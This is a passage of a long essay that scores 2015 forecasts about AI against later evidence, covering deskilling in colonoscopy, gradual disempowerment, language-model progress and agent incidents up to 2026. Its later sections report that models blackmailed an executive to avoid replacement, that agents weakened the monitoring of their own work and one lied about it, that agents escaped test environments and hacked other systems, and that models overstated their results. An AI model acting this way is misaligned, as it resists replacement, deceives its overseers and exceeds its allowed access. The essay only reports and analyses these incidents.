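This explains overreliance better than Eliza does, because it doesn't require anyone to be naive. A bank that has watched the program succeed a million times has excellent evidence about similar loans but very little about any others. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also made a more modest claim than Dennett. They allowed that people might eventually have to worry about an all-powerful machine, but thought people should first worry about machines making decisions that the machines aren't intelligent enough to make.

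Nicholas Carr added the problem of speed. Knight Capital's faulty trading software made more than four million deals, about 1,500 a second, before the firm's programmers could find and fix the fault. The firm's staff still knew how to trade but had no time to step in. A company could therefore meet both of Dennett's conditions and still lose control.

The musician Brian Eno was untroubled by this ignorance. Describing his plans for the day at his cottage, he admitted that he didn't understand how the heating oil, the radio or the supermarket worked. He compared civilisation to a supercomputer that people have lived with happily for thousands of years. But Eno can rely on people who understand each part of the supermarket's business, even if he never meets them, while there may be nobody who understands the loan program.

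### Machines that work too well

Michael Vassar, a co-founder of the medical research firm MetaMed, was worried even about machines that make few mistakes. He thought patients would be much safer if hospitals left every decision to machines. If self-driving cars nearly ended road deaths, he thought, people would consider it irresponsible to drive themselves, and governments would probably forbid it. He asked whether the same might happen to investors who depart from proven practice, or to ways of educating children that lead to lower incomes.

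Machines can't easily represent a value such as a good life, so Vassar expected people to replace it with something measurable, such as levels of serotonin and dopamine. This is Russell's problem of the missing variables, but here a whole society does the optimising. Suppose one school makes its pupils miserable but raises their later incomes by 5%, while another makes its pupils happy and raises their later incomes by 4%. A program that compares only incomes will recommend the first school.

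Governments have long judged schools by exam results without AI, and they have sometimes changed what they measure. Vassar called the danger existential in Bostrom's broad sense of a drastic loss of future possibilities. A mistake would have to be nearly permanent to cause such a loss. He wrote that control becomes harder to take back as people leave more decisions to machines, which is plausible, but he didn't explain why taking it back would become impossible.

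John Markoff, a technology reporter at *The New York Times*, was more concerned about people losing skills. He cited growing evidence that relying on GPS weakens spatial memory, and he claimed that the Romans let Greek slaves think for them until they could no longer think independently. The Roman story is doubtful as history. Markoff proposed designing machines as colleagues instead of servants, like a musical accompanist. This might keep people practising, but they are likely to overestimate how much a machine understands when it seems like a colleague, so his proposal could worsen the other problem Dennett raised.

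The physicist Haim Harari was less afraid of thinking machines than of people who think like machines. In one of his examples, a school text said you could see for "approximately 100 miles" from a mountain, and a translator changed this to 160.934 km. In another, a rule stops someone from making an old bathroom accessible because the building can't have a lift. These are good examples of mindless rule-following, but officials behaved like this long before computers. Harari also complained of clever people who reach a conclusion after reading one line of text between dozens of emails. He thought them no better than a moderately intelligent machine that analyses plenty of information first, but this comparison seems to favour letting the machine decide.

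### People who trust machines too little

The economist Richard Thaler did think that people should let machines decide more often. He cited research pioneered by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, which found that simple statistical models beat leading experts at almost any routine decision, from detecting fraud to judging how severe a tumour is. Yet employers still interview candidates to decide whom to hire. Interviews hardly predict who will do the job well, and compared with a model based on relevant grades they mostly add noise and prejudice. Thaler's explanation was that interviewers accept that other people are bad at interviewing but believe they are good at it themselves.

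His other example was American football, in which a team has four attempts to advance ten yards. On the fourth, most teams kick the ball away so that their opponents will start further back. In 2006 the economist David Romer published a paper showing that they do this far too often, and later studies with more data confirmed this. *The New York Times* ran an online program that calculated the best choice in every game. Thaler wrote in 2015 that coaches had not changed their habits at all.

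Thaler and Dennett can both be right, because people may trust machines too much at some tasks and too little at others. Thaler's examples involve experts who are proud of their own judgement, while Dennett's involve tasks that people are glad to hand over. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer hoped that robot doctors would make patients think for themselves, because patients might not trust a machine out of habit as they do a human doctor.

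People can also easily mistake sensible trust for overreliance. Suppose a program is right in 90 cases out of 100 and a doctor is right in 80. A doctor who always follows the program will make ten mistakes, including some in cases the doctor would have got right alone. Researchers call this automation bias. But the doctor would have made 20 mistakes without the program, so these cases by themselves don't show that following it was unwise. For that, we would need to know whether the doctor could have told in advance which advice to reject.

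### Colonoscopies after the AI is off

Markoff's GPS studies were the only evidence of lost skill in these essays. Better evidence has since come from medicine, though not much of it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and an AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The centres switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system's introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

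Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so it could have been small or large. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male, but the association with AI remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

I doubt that disuse explains this, though it looks like a case of "use it or lose it", Dennett's phrase for the decay of skills. The doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average, and in the later period they still did 47% of the study's colonoscopies without AI. People are unlikely to forget a skill in three months while they practise it on almost every second patient. It's more likely that the doctors began to look at the screen differently, as if waiting for the machine to mark something. Zhou (2025),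 in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, mentions an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when they used such a system. Rogelberg (2025) reported that Romańczyk also suspected that overreliance explained part of the fall.

AI may not have caused the fall. The researchers didn't randomly assign the before and after periods, and Zhou pointed out that they hadn't reported how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

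A larger Norwegian trial found no such effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted how often a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
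| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better while they had the AI. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no lasting gain or loss in either group. But the trial wasn't large enough to rule out a serious loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the odds ratio extends down to 0.76, which would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland.

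The two results may also be compatible. The Polish doctors were switching between working with AI and without it, while the Norwegians had stopped using it completely. Pedersen and colleagues suggested that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, the loss is more like a bad habit than the decay Dennett feared. A three-year Japanese study also found that unaided detection did not decline, which an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called reassuring. A 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

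Even a real loss of skill might be worth accepting. Suppose a doctor finds adenomas in 28% of patients before using AI, then in 36% with it and 22% without it. The eight-point gain is about the average that Zhou reported from 44 randomised trials. If the doctor uses AI for a share *p* of patients, the overall detection rate is 36*p* + 22(1 − *p*) percent, which exceeds 28% when *p* is above 6/14, or about 43%. A hospital therefore gains overall if it uses the AI most of the time, but may lose if it uses it only occasionally. At Zhou's own hospital, however, the AI made no significant difference to detection, so even a small loss of skill there would not be worth accepting.

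The Norwegian trial may also contain an example of Thaler's problem. The experienced doctors gained nothing from the AI, and the researchers suggested that some may have been reluctant to use it properly. Some doctors find the system's sound signal disturbing. The researchers didn't measure this reluctance, though, and the AI might not have helped these doctors even if they had used it properly.

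There is less evidence about thinking in general. Zhou mentions a study of essay writers in which those who used ChatGPT showed the least brain activity. We would expect this if the tool saved them work, as a calculator does, and it doesn't show whether they later wrote worse without it.

None of these studies tests Dennett's claim that people give machines authority beyond their competence. The doctors stayed in charge, and the AI did the job its makers had designed it for. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) partly supports him. It warns that people who treat AI systems as human may grant them authority they haven't earned, and that organisations may exaggerate the systems' independence, which hides the decisions of the people behind them. But it doesn't measure how often this happens.

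### Whether one danger distracts from the other

Dennett claimed that fear of superintelligence distracts people from overreliance. This could mean that the fear makes people worry less about overreliance, or that it draws away money and researchers. He offered no evidence for either. In the same collection, Tegmark, by contrast, asked people not to let skeptical "red herrings" distract them from research on making AI beneficial.

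Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risk makes people worry less about present harms. According to DIZH, a Zurich research programme on digitalisation, they ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants who read about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophes but no less concerned about present harms. Gilardi concluded in the University of Zurich's announcement that the debate shouldn't be "either-or".

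The experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of Dennett's claim, since people apparently don't have a fixed amount of worry to share out. But they couldn't show how governments and universities, which do have fixed budgets, choose what to fund.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examined a more political version of the argument, in which talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now by attracting investment, letting technology executives dominate the debate, and turning lawmakers towards the future. The philosophers agreed that funding for generative AI had grown nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but found no evidence that talk of extinction had caused this. They thought it more likely that ChatGPT had increased both the investment and the fear. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute,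 which campaigns on existential risk from AI, but their objection is sound.

The two dangers may also be connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that political and social harm from existing AI could make other existential risks worse. If so, work on the present harm would also reduce those risks.

### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), published ten years after Dennett's essay, gives the fullest account of such a connection. It argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future through small improvements in AI, even if no machine ever tries to seize power.

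Kulveit and colleagues started with why economies and governments serve people. One reason is that people vote and choose what to buy. The other, which they thought easier to overlook, is that economies and governments depend on people. Companies need workers, who then have wages to spend. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If machines can do all this work better, that dependence ends. They compared the result to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

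They expected people to hand over the work because anyone who refused would lose to competitors. This is Dennett's idea that every step makes good sense locally, but sensible steps can add up to a bad result. Suppose 100 companies each consider replacing human decision-makers with AI. Each replacement saves the company that makes it $10 million, but the loss of human oversight costs all 100 companies, including that one, $0.5 million each. Whatever the others do, each company is $9.5 million better off if it makes the change. If they all do, each saves $10 million but loses $50 million.

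The loss would also spread from one system to another. Companies that grow rich from AI can lobby governments and influence public opinion. If people then ask the government to support them with taxes on AI, they come to rely on a government that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues thought all this could happen even if every individual AI followed its instructions exactly. They admitted that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

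*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response, disputes the economic step. People who lose their wages may still own shares and land. If machines own nothing, all the income goes to human owners, and AI can invest it for them. The few people who run the leading states and companies would also have strong reasons to keep control, and honest AI advisers would warn them if they were losing it. The response therefore concludes that a small group is more likely to end up with nearly all the power. It estimates that everyone losing power, even though the AIs do what people want, is about a tenth as likely as that result or a catastrophe caused by badly aligned AI.

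That is a reasonable correction, but it won't reassure anyone outside the small group. Formal ownership may not be enough to keep control, either. British ministers still govern in the King's name, but he has almost no say in what they do. English kings knew they were losing power, though, because Parliament's side beheaded one and drove another from the throne.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticised Kulveit and colleagues' theory for leaving out this kind of struggle and describing the processes that make the problem worse but none that would slow it down. People form movements, make new laws and sometimes refuse to use a technology. They also react to what they expect, as when customers make a bank fail by withdrawing their money because they believe it will fail. Jedlička therefore thought that the expectation of very powerful AI might cause serious conflict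 before any such AI existed.

Resistance is a good reason to doubt that people will gradually become powerless. But people resist more readily when they can see who is harming them. Most of the handovers Dennett describes are conveniences that people choose for themselves, such as GPS, so it is much harder to organise resistance to them.

### When the machines are competent

Dennett's conclusion was about "clueless" machines given authority beyond their competence. His argument doesn't show that anything is wrong with relying on a machine that is very good at the work people give it. Part of it still applies, because a machine can be superb at most tasks and poor at a few. The tasks it does poorly are then harder to identify, because people will have fewer failures to learn from and less skill at recognising them.

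When a machine does a task well, what matters most is its goals. If they are good, handing over control may be wise. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that it could be a grave mistake to keep decisions from machines that are wiser and better motivated than people, and compares human judgement beside such machines to a ten-year-old's. If the goals are slightly wrong, a competent machine is more dangerous than an incompetent one because it will pursue them more effectively.

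The overreliance Dennett warned about would also worsen the danger he called a distraction. Dietterich wanted people to limit the resources they give to new systems, and Omohundro expected capable machines to seek resources for themselves. A society that relies on machines for everything would already have given them money, computers and authority, so a machine with bad goals would have little left to seize. People who had forgotten how to run their hospitals and power stations would also suffer greatly if they switched it off.

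Both of Dennett's conditions would therefore also be useful against a superintelligence, especially early on, when people might still be able to take back control. But maintaining human skills means accepting worse results. If AI raises the detection of adenomas by eight percentage points and a hospital switches it off one day in five so that doctors can practise, the average detection rate falls by 1.6 points, and doctors miss adenomas in about 16 more patients out of every 1,000. By Dennett's own reasoning, using the better diagnostician is morally obligatory, so patients seen on a day when the AI was off could fairly complain that their doctor hadn't used it.

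## How the predictions and their authors' views fared after large language models

Few of the 2015 forecasts included a date. Contributors wrote "any time soon" or "in the next few decades", so events could prove them wrong early but could hardly ever confirm them. Large language models came later. These networks learn from enormous amounts of text by predicting the next word. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and ChatGPT in late 2022, and had reached GPT-6 by 2026. No contributor described such a system in detail, though Andy Clark came close.

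### The pace of progress

Pinker's claim that progress was "hype-defyingly slow" was defensible as a description of 2015, but he also relied on it as a forecast, and the forecast failed. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026), Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who thinks AI may well kill everyone, recalled a later prediction of Pinker's, from a 2022 dispute about a question that GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong. The models had to say how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then adds another. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had also written for Edge in 2015, had noticed the failure. Alexander expected larger models to get such questions right and, by his account, Pinker guessed that they wouldn't, but GPT-4 got them right.

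In 2023 Pinker observed that large language models couldn't work out that a person alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would improve exponentially. By October 2026, as Alexander noted, an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Alexander is an opponent of Pinker's and chose the forecasts that make him look worst, but it is hard to think of any that would make "hype-defyingly slow" look right.

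Pinker also predicted in his Edge essay that people would probably never have the sustained motivation to build a machine that exceeds the human mind. Several of the world's most valuable companies now say they aim to build one. Pinker listed designer babies as a failed prediction, but in November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited. Nobody has yet built Pinker's other examples, such as underwater cities.

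Anthony Aguirre's predictions are easier to score because he gave probabilities and a definition. He defined general AI as a system that "can formulate abstract concepts based on experience", reason and plan with them, and act on the results. He gave about a 1% chance that such a system would exist within ten years, by January 2025.

By then OpenAI's o1 model could reason through problems step by step, and an Anthropic model could operate a computer by moving the cursor and typing. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require inferring an abstract rule from a few coloured grids. François Chollet, who designed the puzzles, still didn't consider o3 a general AI, because it failed at some very easy tasks. The phrase "based on experience" also makes it harder to judge the prediction generously, since these models learned almost everything in training and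 little from what they did afterwards. The case was therefore borderline in January 2025, but it is much less so in December 2026, because AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

If we count Aguirre's definition as met by the deadline, the leading researchers in the survey that MIRI cited did better than he did, because they had given a 10% chance by 2024, ten times his 1%. If we count it as unmet, Aguirre did better, but only by a factor of 1.1 (0.99 to 0.90). He therefore risked much more than he could gain by being so confident. His other estimate, a 10% chance by 2045, now looks far too low on any reading of his definition.

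He had wrongly assumed that engineers would need almost as much computation as evolution used. They didn't have to repeat the process, because people had written down much of what they had learned through evolution and culture, and a machine could start from that writing.

Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015), in *General Purpose Learning Machines*, thought that the remaining problems would take "a generation of talented researchers" to solve. The phrase is too vague to be much of a prediction. If a generation is 25 years, the forecast runs until 2040 and cannot be judged yet. If they meant one cohort of people, it may turn out to be exactly right, since many of those who built the language models were students in 2015. Legg had been more precise at the end of 2011, when he wrote on his blog that his estimate for human-level AI had a mean of 2028, only 13 years after the essay.

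### The gymnast, the novel and the servant

Schank wrote that IBM's Watson would not understand the question if you asked it why a disabled person would compete in the Olympics. That was true of Watson, but current chatbots can respond by discussing ambition, pride and the one-legged gymnast George Eyser. You can still deny, as Searle would, that they understand any of this. But Schank offered the question as a test that a machine without understanding would fail, so anyone who claims that chatbots understand nothing now needs a different test.

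He made the same mistake about his own research. He was building a program that would tell people the right story at the right moment. His team had recorded thousands of experts' stories on video, and someone had to label each one with its point, the goals it involved and the problems the expert had faced. He wrote in his Edge essay that "only people can do this," but a language model can now do it in seconds.

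Schank did much better on robots. He wanted a household servant that could understand "you overcooked that again", learn from its mistakes and get around a home without breaking things, and he called all of this "way beyond anything we can do". The language is now easy for machines, but the physical work is still hard. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis let general-purpose models control a simulated humanoid, and the best of them succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Google DeepMind reported in the same month that a humanoid had picked and packed car parts on a production line with 96% success, but a production line is much more orderly than a kitchen.

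Michael Vassar thought that writing a novel, seducing a lover and building a company were "far beyond the abilities of intelligent tools". Of the three, machines managed the novel first, at least in length. In September 2023 Amazon limited authors to self-publishing three books a day, after machine-written books had begun to appear in its shop. Rie Kudan, who won Japan's Akutagawa Prize in January 2024, said that about 5% of her novel came straight from ChatGPT. Critics would have to judge whether a machine has written a good novel alone. Vassar didn't say how good the novel had to be, so his claim fails only if any novel counts. In the same essay he wrote that automated nursing wasn't "even on the horizon". That claim has lasted, because nursing involves physical work such as turning a patient over in bed.

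Stanislas Dehaene predicted how people would react once a machine kept track of what it knew and what its user knew: "we will immediately call it a 'thinking machine'". Current assistants carry information from one task to the next and adjust explanations to the person asking, imperfectly but much better than the navigation software he complained about. People have not agreed to call them thinking machines, and they argue about it more than they did in 2015.

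Brooks wrote that fears of runaway AI were "not even remotely well grounded", and that people were grossly overestimating what machines could do "today and in the next few decades". The second claim can be checked, and for software it has already proved wrong, with most of those decades still to come. A current model shown the collage of baby parts he imagined will identify it as a collage and probably describe it as disturbing. Progress has been much slower on telling a robot where to reach, as it has on Schank's servant. The first claim was a judgement about danger, which better image recognition can neither confirm nor refute.

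### Gopnik's three-year-old

Alison Gopnik began her Edge essay by asking whether machines could ever be as smart as a three-year-old. She noted that researchers had been bad at guessing which tasks would be hard for machines. They expected chess and proving theorems to be difficult, but these turned out to be easier than recognising an object or picking it up.

Gopnik then separated two kinds of learning. In the first, the learner detects statistical patterns, which babies do well and deep learning does on a vast scale. But a machine needed millions of labelled pictures to recognise a cat, while a small child needs a few examples. People had also done most of the task for the machine by framing the cat, photographing it and labelling the picture. In the second, the learner forms a hypothesis and tests it. She compared the astronomers Tycho Brahe, who could predict where the stars would be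 from his many observations, and Johannes Kepler, whose theory let him predict things Brahe could not have foreseen.

Machines were also getting good at testing hypotheses. Given a set of hypotheses and some data, they could calculate how probable each one was. She thought the really hard problem was deciding which of infinitely many hypotheses are worth testing. Preschoolers are uncannily good at picking strange ideas that turn out to be right, sometimes better than adults, and nobody knew how they did it. Until somebody found out, she concluded, the most powerful computers would be "no match for the smallest and weakest humans".

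She was right about the data, and still is. Meta trained its Llama 3 model, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens (word fragments), or around 11 trillion words. The organisers of the BabyLM challenge, a competition to train models on as little text as a child gets, estimate that a child is exposed to fewer than 100 million words by age 13. Llama 3 was therefore trained on over 100,000 times as many words, and the gap is even larger for a three-year-old.

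Her conclusion has held up less well. Nobody has explained how children think of good hypotheses, yet machines have found proofs that mathematicians had failed to find for generations. Building a machine that can beat adults at an adult's task did not require understanding children first. She could answer that mathematics suits machines because they can try enormous numbers of ideas and check each one, while a child gets only a few tries. That seems right to me, and it makes her question about efficiency more interesting than her prediction.

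Gopnik tested the point with Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023). They asked children, adults and language models how to draw a circle without a compass. The choices were a ruler, which people associate with compasses; a teapot, which has a round base; and a stove. The children mostly chose the teapot, while the models of the time chose it less often. A newer model would very likely do better on so simple a question, and its training data may include the paper.

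By then she had a general account of what these models are. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), which she wrote with three co-authors, compares them to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use what others have worked out. On this view, asking whether a language model is as clever as a person is a category mistake, like asking whether a library is. The idea is already visible in her 2015 remark about who had labelled the cats.

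Her account explains well where a model's knowledge comes from, but it fits agents less well. Unlike a library, an agent can book flights or break into other computer systems. If a company gives a model tools, a task and a week to work on it, people have to ask what it will do, whatever they think of its mind. Her other examples, markets and bureaucracies, are closer to agents, and Hillis would have pointed out that people often lose control of those.

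### Clark and the food chain

Andy Clark made the best forecast in the collection, though he called it "possibly outrageous" and "at least a little playful". He argued against the idea that learning machines would become alien. People who held that idea usually reasoned that the best way to make a machine solve hard problems is to have it find patterns within patterns in huge amounts of data, and that its makers won't know in detail what it has learned. They concluded that its way of thinking will be foreign to us, and that it might turn on us for reasons we can't understand.

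Clark accepted everything up to the conclusion. He based his objection on what he called the "big data food chain". A machine that only works on protein folding can learn from data about proteins. But a machine with general intelligence needs general facts about the world, and the largest source of these is what people have written and photographed. It would have to learn from "a zillion images of bouncing babies", cats and "potatoes that look like the Pope". The concepts that best predict such data are the ones people used when they produced it, so the machine's concepts would become more human as it learned.

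Many philosophers and roboticists held that only something with a body that can act in the world can understand it as people do. Clark had spent much of his career studying the importance of the body, but he thought a machine might learn enough from the records left by creatures that have one, since even gut feelings and fear leave traces in text. He also thought that if such machines turned on us, they would do so in "all-too-familiar" ways, and he hoped people could prevent this by giving them due respect and freedom.

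The way language models learn explains why he was right about the concepts. In training, the model reads part of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the token that actually follows, so a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The training program then adjusts the network slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this trillions of times. Suppose that in a story Anna puts her keys in a drawer, Ben moves them to a shelf while she is out, and Anna comes home to get them. The next words are "She opens the drawer". After "opens the", a model that tracks only where the keys are will predict "shelf" and get a large penalty. To predict such words well, it has to represent what Anna believes, which it can learn without anyone programming it in.

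Models trained like this also pick up human weaknesses. Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning* (2022) that models judge arguments partly by whether they believe the conclusion. For example, people often accept the argument "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" because the conclusion is true, even though it doesn't follow. The models tended to make the same kind of mistake, which the sort of alien intelligence Clark was arguing against would have no reason to make.

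Language models resemble people less in how they compute. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced how one of its Claude models added 36 and 59. One path in the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the 1, as children learn to do at school. It got this explanation, but not its method, from human text. So Clark was right about the models' concepts and conversation, but those who expected something alien were partly right about how the models work.

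Training methods have also changed. After training a model on internet text, companies train it further on problems with checkable answers and reward whatever reasoning works. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used this method for almost all of R1-Zero's further training, and reported in January 2025 that the model's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. This kind of training does nothing to make a model think more like a human, so the more companies use it, the less Clark's argument applies.

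He was too hopeful about the machines' character, joking that they were more in danger of becoming "super-Mario freaks" than supervillains. But the human text that models learn from is full of supervillains. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained a version of GPT-4o on examples of insecure computer code and then asked it about unrelated topics. It sometimes replied that AI should enslave humans. In another experiment that year, Anthropic gave models from several companies access to fictional emails, and many of the models threatened to reveal an executive's affair to stop him from replacing them. Blackmail is an all-too-familiar way of turning on someone, but it is less clear that respect and freedom would have prevented it.

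Clark's argument also undermines a test that Pinker proposed in 2015. Pinker wrote that he would take machine consciousness seriously if a robot asked, unprompted, why it had subjective experiences. A machine trained on what people have written about consciousness may well ask that, so the question would be very weak evidence that the machine is conscious.

### Ordinary precautions in 2026

Pinker expected engineers to make AI safe with the common sense they apply to table saws, "with humans wielding the screwdriver at every stage". Some of the record supports him. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model after internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. The company's safety chief said the model fell short of its standards on alignment, meaning how well a model does what people intend. OpenAI released a later model in November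 instead.

The rest of the record is worse for Pinker. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to *Fortune*'s *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In one of them, an agent breached an Australian government health portal in June, and the government heard about it only in September. Pinker could fairly say that this is the feedback he had in mind, since people found the faults and nobody died. But a three-month delay in telling the injured party doesn't fit his picture of humans wielding the screwdriver at every stage.

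Pinker had also seen no reason why an AI would want to disable its safeguards. On 20 October OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their own work. One agent then falsely denied doing so. The company suggested that this behavior might be harmless over-persistence but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. The agents need not have wanted to depose anyone to weaken these safeguards.

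Dietterich had said that limiting a new system's resources was easy. By December 2026, according to Reuters, both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed cases of agents that escaped their test environments and hacked other systems. Limiting resources is still good advice, but these cases show that it is not easy.

Robert Provine, a neuroscientist who studied laughter, wrote in his Edge essay that there was "no indication" people would have trouble keeping machines on a leash. He reasoned that humans are cunning, deceptive and unpredictable, which would befuddle less imaginative opponents. Machines can now deceive people too. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that one of the faults of the shelved OpenAI model was that it deceived people more.

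The roboticist Joshua Bongard, whose essay MIRI excerpted, was a better guide. He expected the danger to depend on "how much leeway we give them" in reaching their goals. He thought a machine told to take broken widgets off a conveyor belt would be useful but dull, while one told to survive, reproduce and improve as best it could would be fascinating, but we probably wouldn't survive it for long. The agents of 2026 are somewhere in between, and most of the incidents happened because a company had given them a broad task and the tools to carry it out.

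Self-improvement has gone more slowly than many people feared. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. Each could run experiments costing thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already read about the method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

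Dietterich's view has held up rather well. He had written that people can sometimes advance mathematics by pure reasoning, while most sciences need experiments, and AI's most spectacular discoveries have been in mathematics. In Epoch's test, the models had to decide which experiments were worth running, which is also Gopnik's hard problem, and they chose badly. But the test covered only two models at one moment, and the trophy question is a reason to be careful about basing a theory on what the current model gets wrong.

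### Those who moved and those who stayed

Daniel Dennett debated superintelligence with Chalmers on Edge in 2019. In *Possible Minds*, a collection Brockman published the same year, he argued that people need intelligent tools, not artificial conscious agents. By 2023 he was much more alarmed. In *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, an essay for *The Atlantic*, he called programs that pass for human beings "the most dangerous artifacts in human history". He wanted governments to punish anyone who made or passed on such fakes as severely as counterfeiters of money, and he wanted companies to mark their systems' output so that devices could detect it.

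Dennett's views changed less than this suggests. In 2015 he was already worried about people who credited Eliza with understanding, and a counterfeit person is a similar program that can pass for human. He still didn't say that a machine would seize power for purposes of its own, but he raised his estimate of how much damage machines he considered mindless could cause. He died in April 2024.

Peter Norvig came to believe that general AI already existed. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), he and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a colleague at Google, argued that the leading language models, despite their flaws, would one day count as the first general AIs, much as ENIAC of 1945 counts as the first general-purpose electronic computer. This fits surprisingly well with his 2015 essay, in which he objected to treating intelligence as a monolithic superpower, since the models he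 considered general still couldn't resolve the conflicts in the Middle East. In 2015 he had worried most about unemployment, but in 2023 he also signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Russell and all three founders of DeepMind signed too.

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of dated predictions about robots, self-driving cars and space travel, and he has scored it publicly every January since. He expected no robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. He also predicted that the next big thing after deep learning would arrive between 2023 and 2027, and he counted this as correct when ChatGPT took off. He hasn't become any more worried about AI. He holds that language models are good at producing what an answer should sound like, which is his old distinction between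 performance and competence. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) he argued that robots can't learn to use their hands from videos, because videos contain no information about touch. This is Clark's argument turned against robots, since there is no huge record of what things feel like for them to learn from.

Pinker's views have stayed closest to his essay. In 2022 he still objected to the idea that a tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination", according to a reader who quoted him in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*. Another reader there suspected that he had never come across instrumental convergence. In September 2026 Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, saying that such debates reward zingers. He stood by his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous", including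 the paperclip machine that uses our bodies as raw material.

He now has a better argument than the one about alpha males. He wrote that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as an amount of power, which they extrapolate from animals to dull humans, clever humans and finally omniscient machines. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that the models that translate best are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events. Researchers have found a similar correlation between abilities, called a general factor, in people, rats and primates.

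The correlation between models doesn't establish a general factor. Skills can improve together because engineers improved all of them, just as cars became faster, safer and more economical over the same decades. But Alexander doesn't need a general factor to make his main point, which is that nobody has a good reason to expect improvement to stop just short of the human level. Pinker's description also fits people, who are good at some problems and bad at others and can learn only by observation and experiment, yet are extremely dangerous to other species.

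On 18 November 2026 his name appeared at the top of *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which describes Anthropic as racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could "escape human control", and concludes that Anthropic isn't a safe AI company. At least six other 2015 contributors signed: Aguirre, Dietterich, Marcus, Tegmark, Metzinger and the geneticist George Church. Only some of them had been worried in 2015.

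Pinker could sign the statement without changing his mind about AI risk, because it attributes the warning about losing control to Anthropic. The signatories themselves call the company's "attempt to amass power" reckless, and someone who thinks the warning is nonsense can still object to that. The Center for AI Safety's announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), goes further and also calls building self-improving AI reckless. The signature does conflict with one of Pinker's claims from 2015, that nobody has a motive to build the kind of AI the statement says Anthropic is racing to build.

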